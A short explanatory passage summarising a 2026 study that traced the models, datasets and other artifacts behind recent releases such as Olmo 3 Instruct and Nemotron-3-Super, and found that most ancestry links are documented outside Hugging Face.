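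Models also inherit from one another through training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the models, datasets and other artifacts that contributed to several recent releases, including indirect contributors such as a model that judged another model's training examples. It found 409 artifacts behind Olmo 3 Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, and 465 behind Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. Some of Olmo's were eight steps removed from the final model.

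Family trees built from Hugging Face records miss most of this ancestry. Of the 9,112 links in the combined graph, 30.5% were documented only in technical reports and 23.5% only in training code, compared with 7.3% only in Hugging Face's documentation. Through such links, a model can acquire a trait from another model without receiving any of its weights or sharing a base with it.
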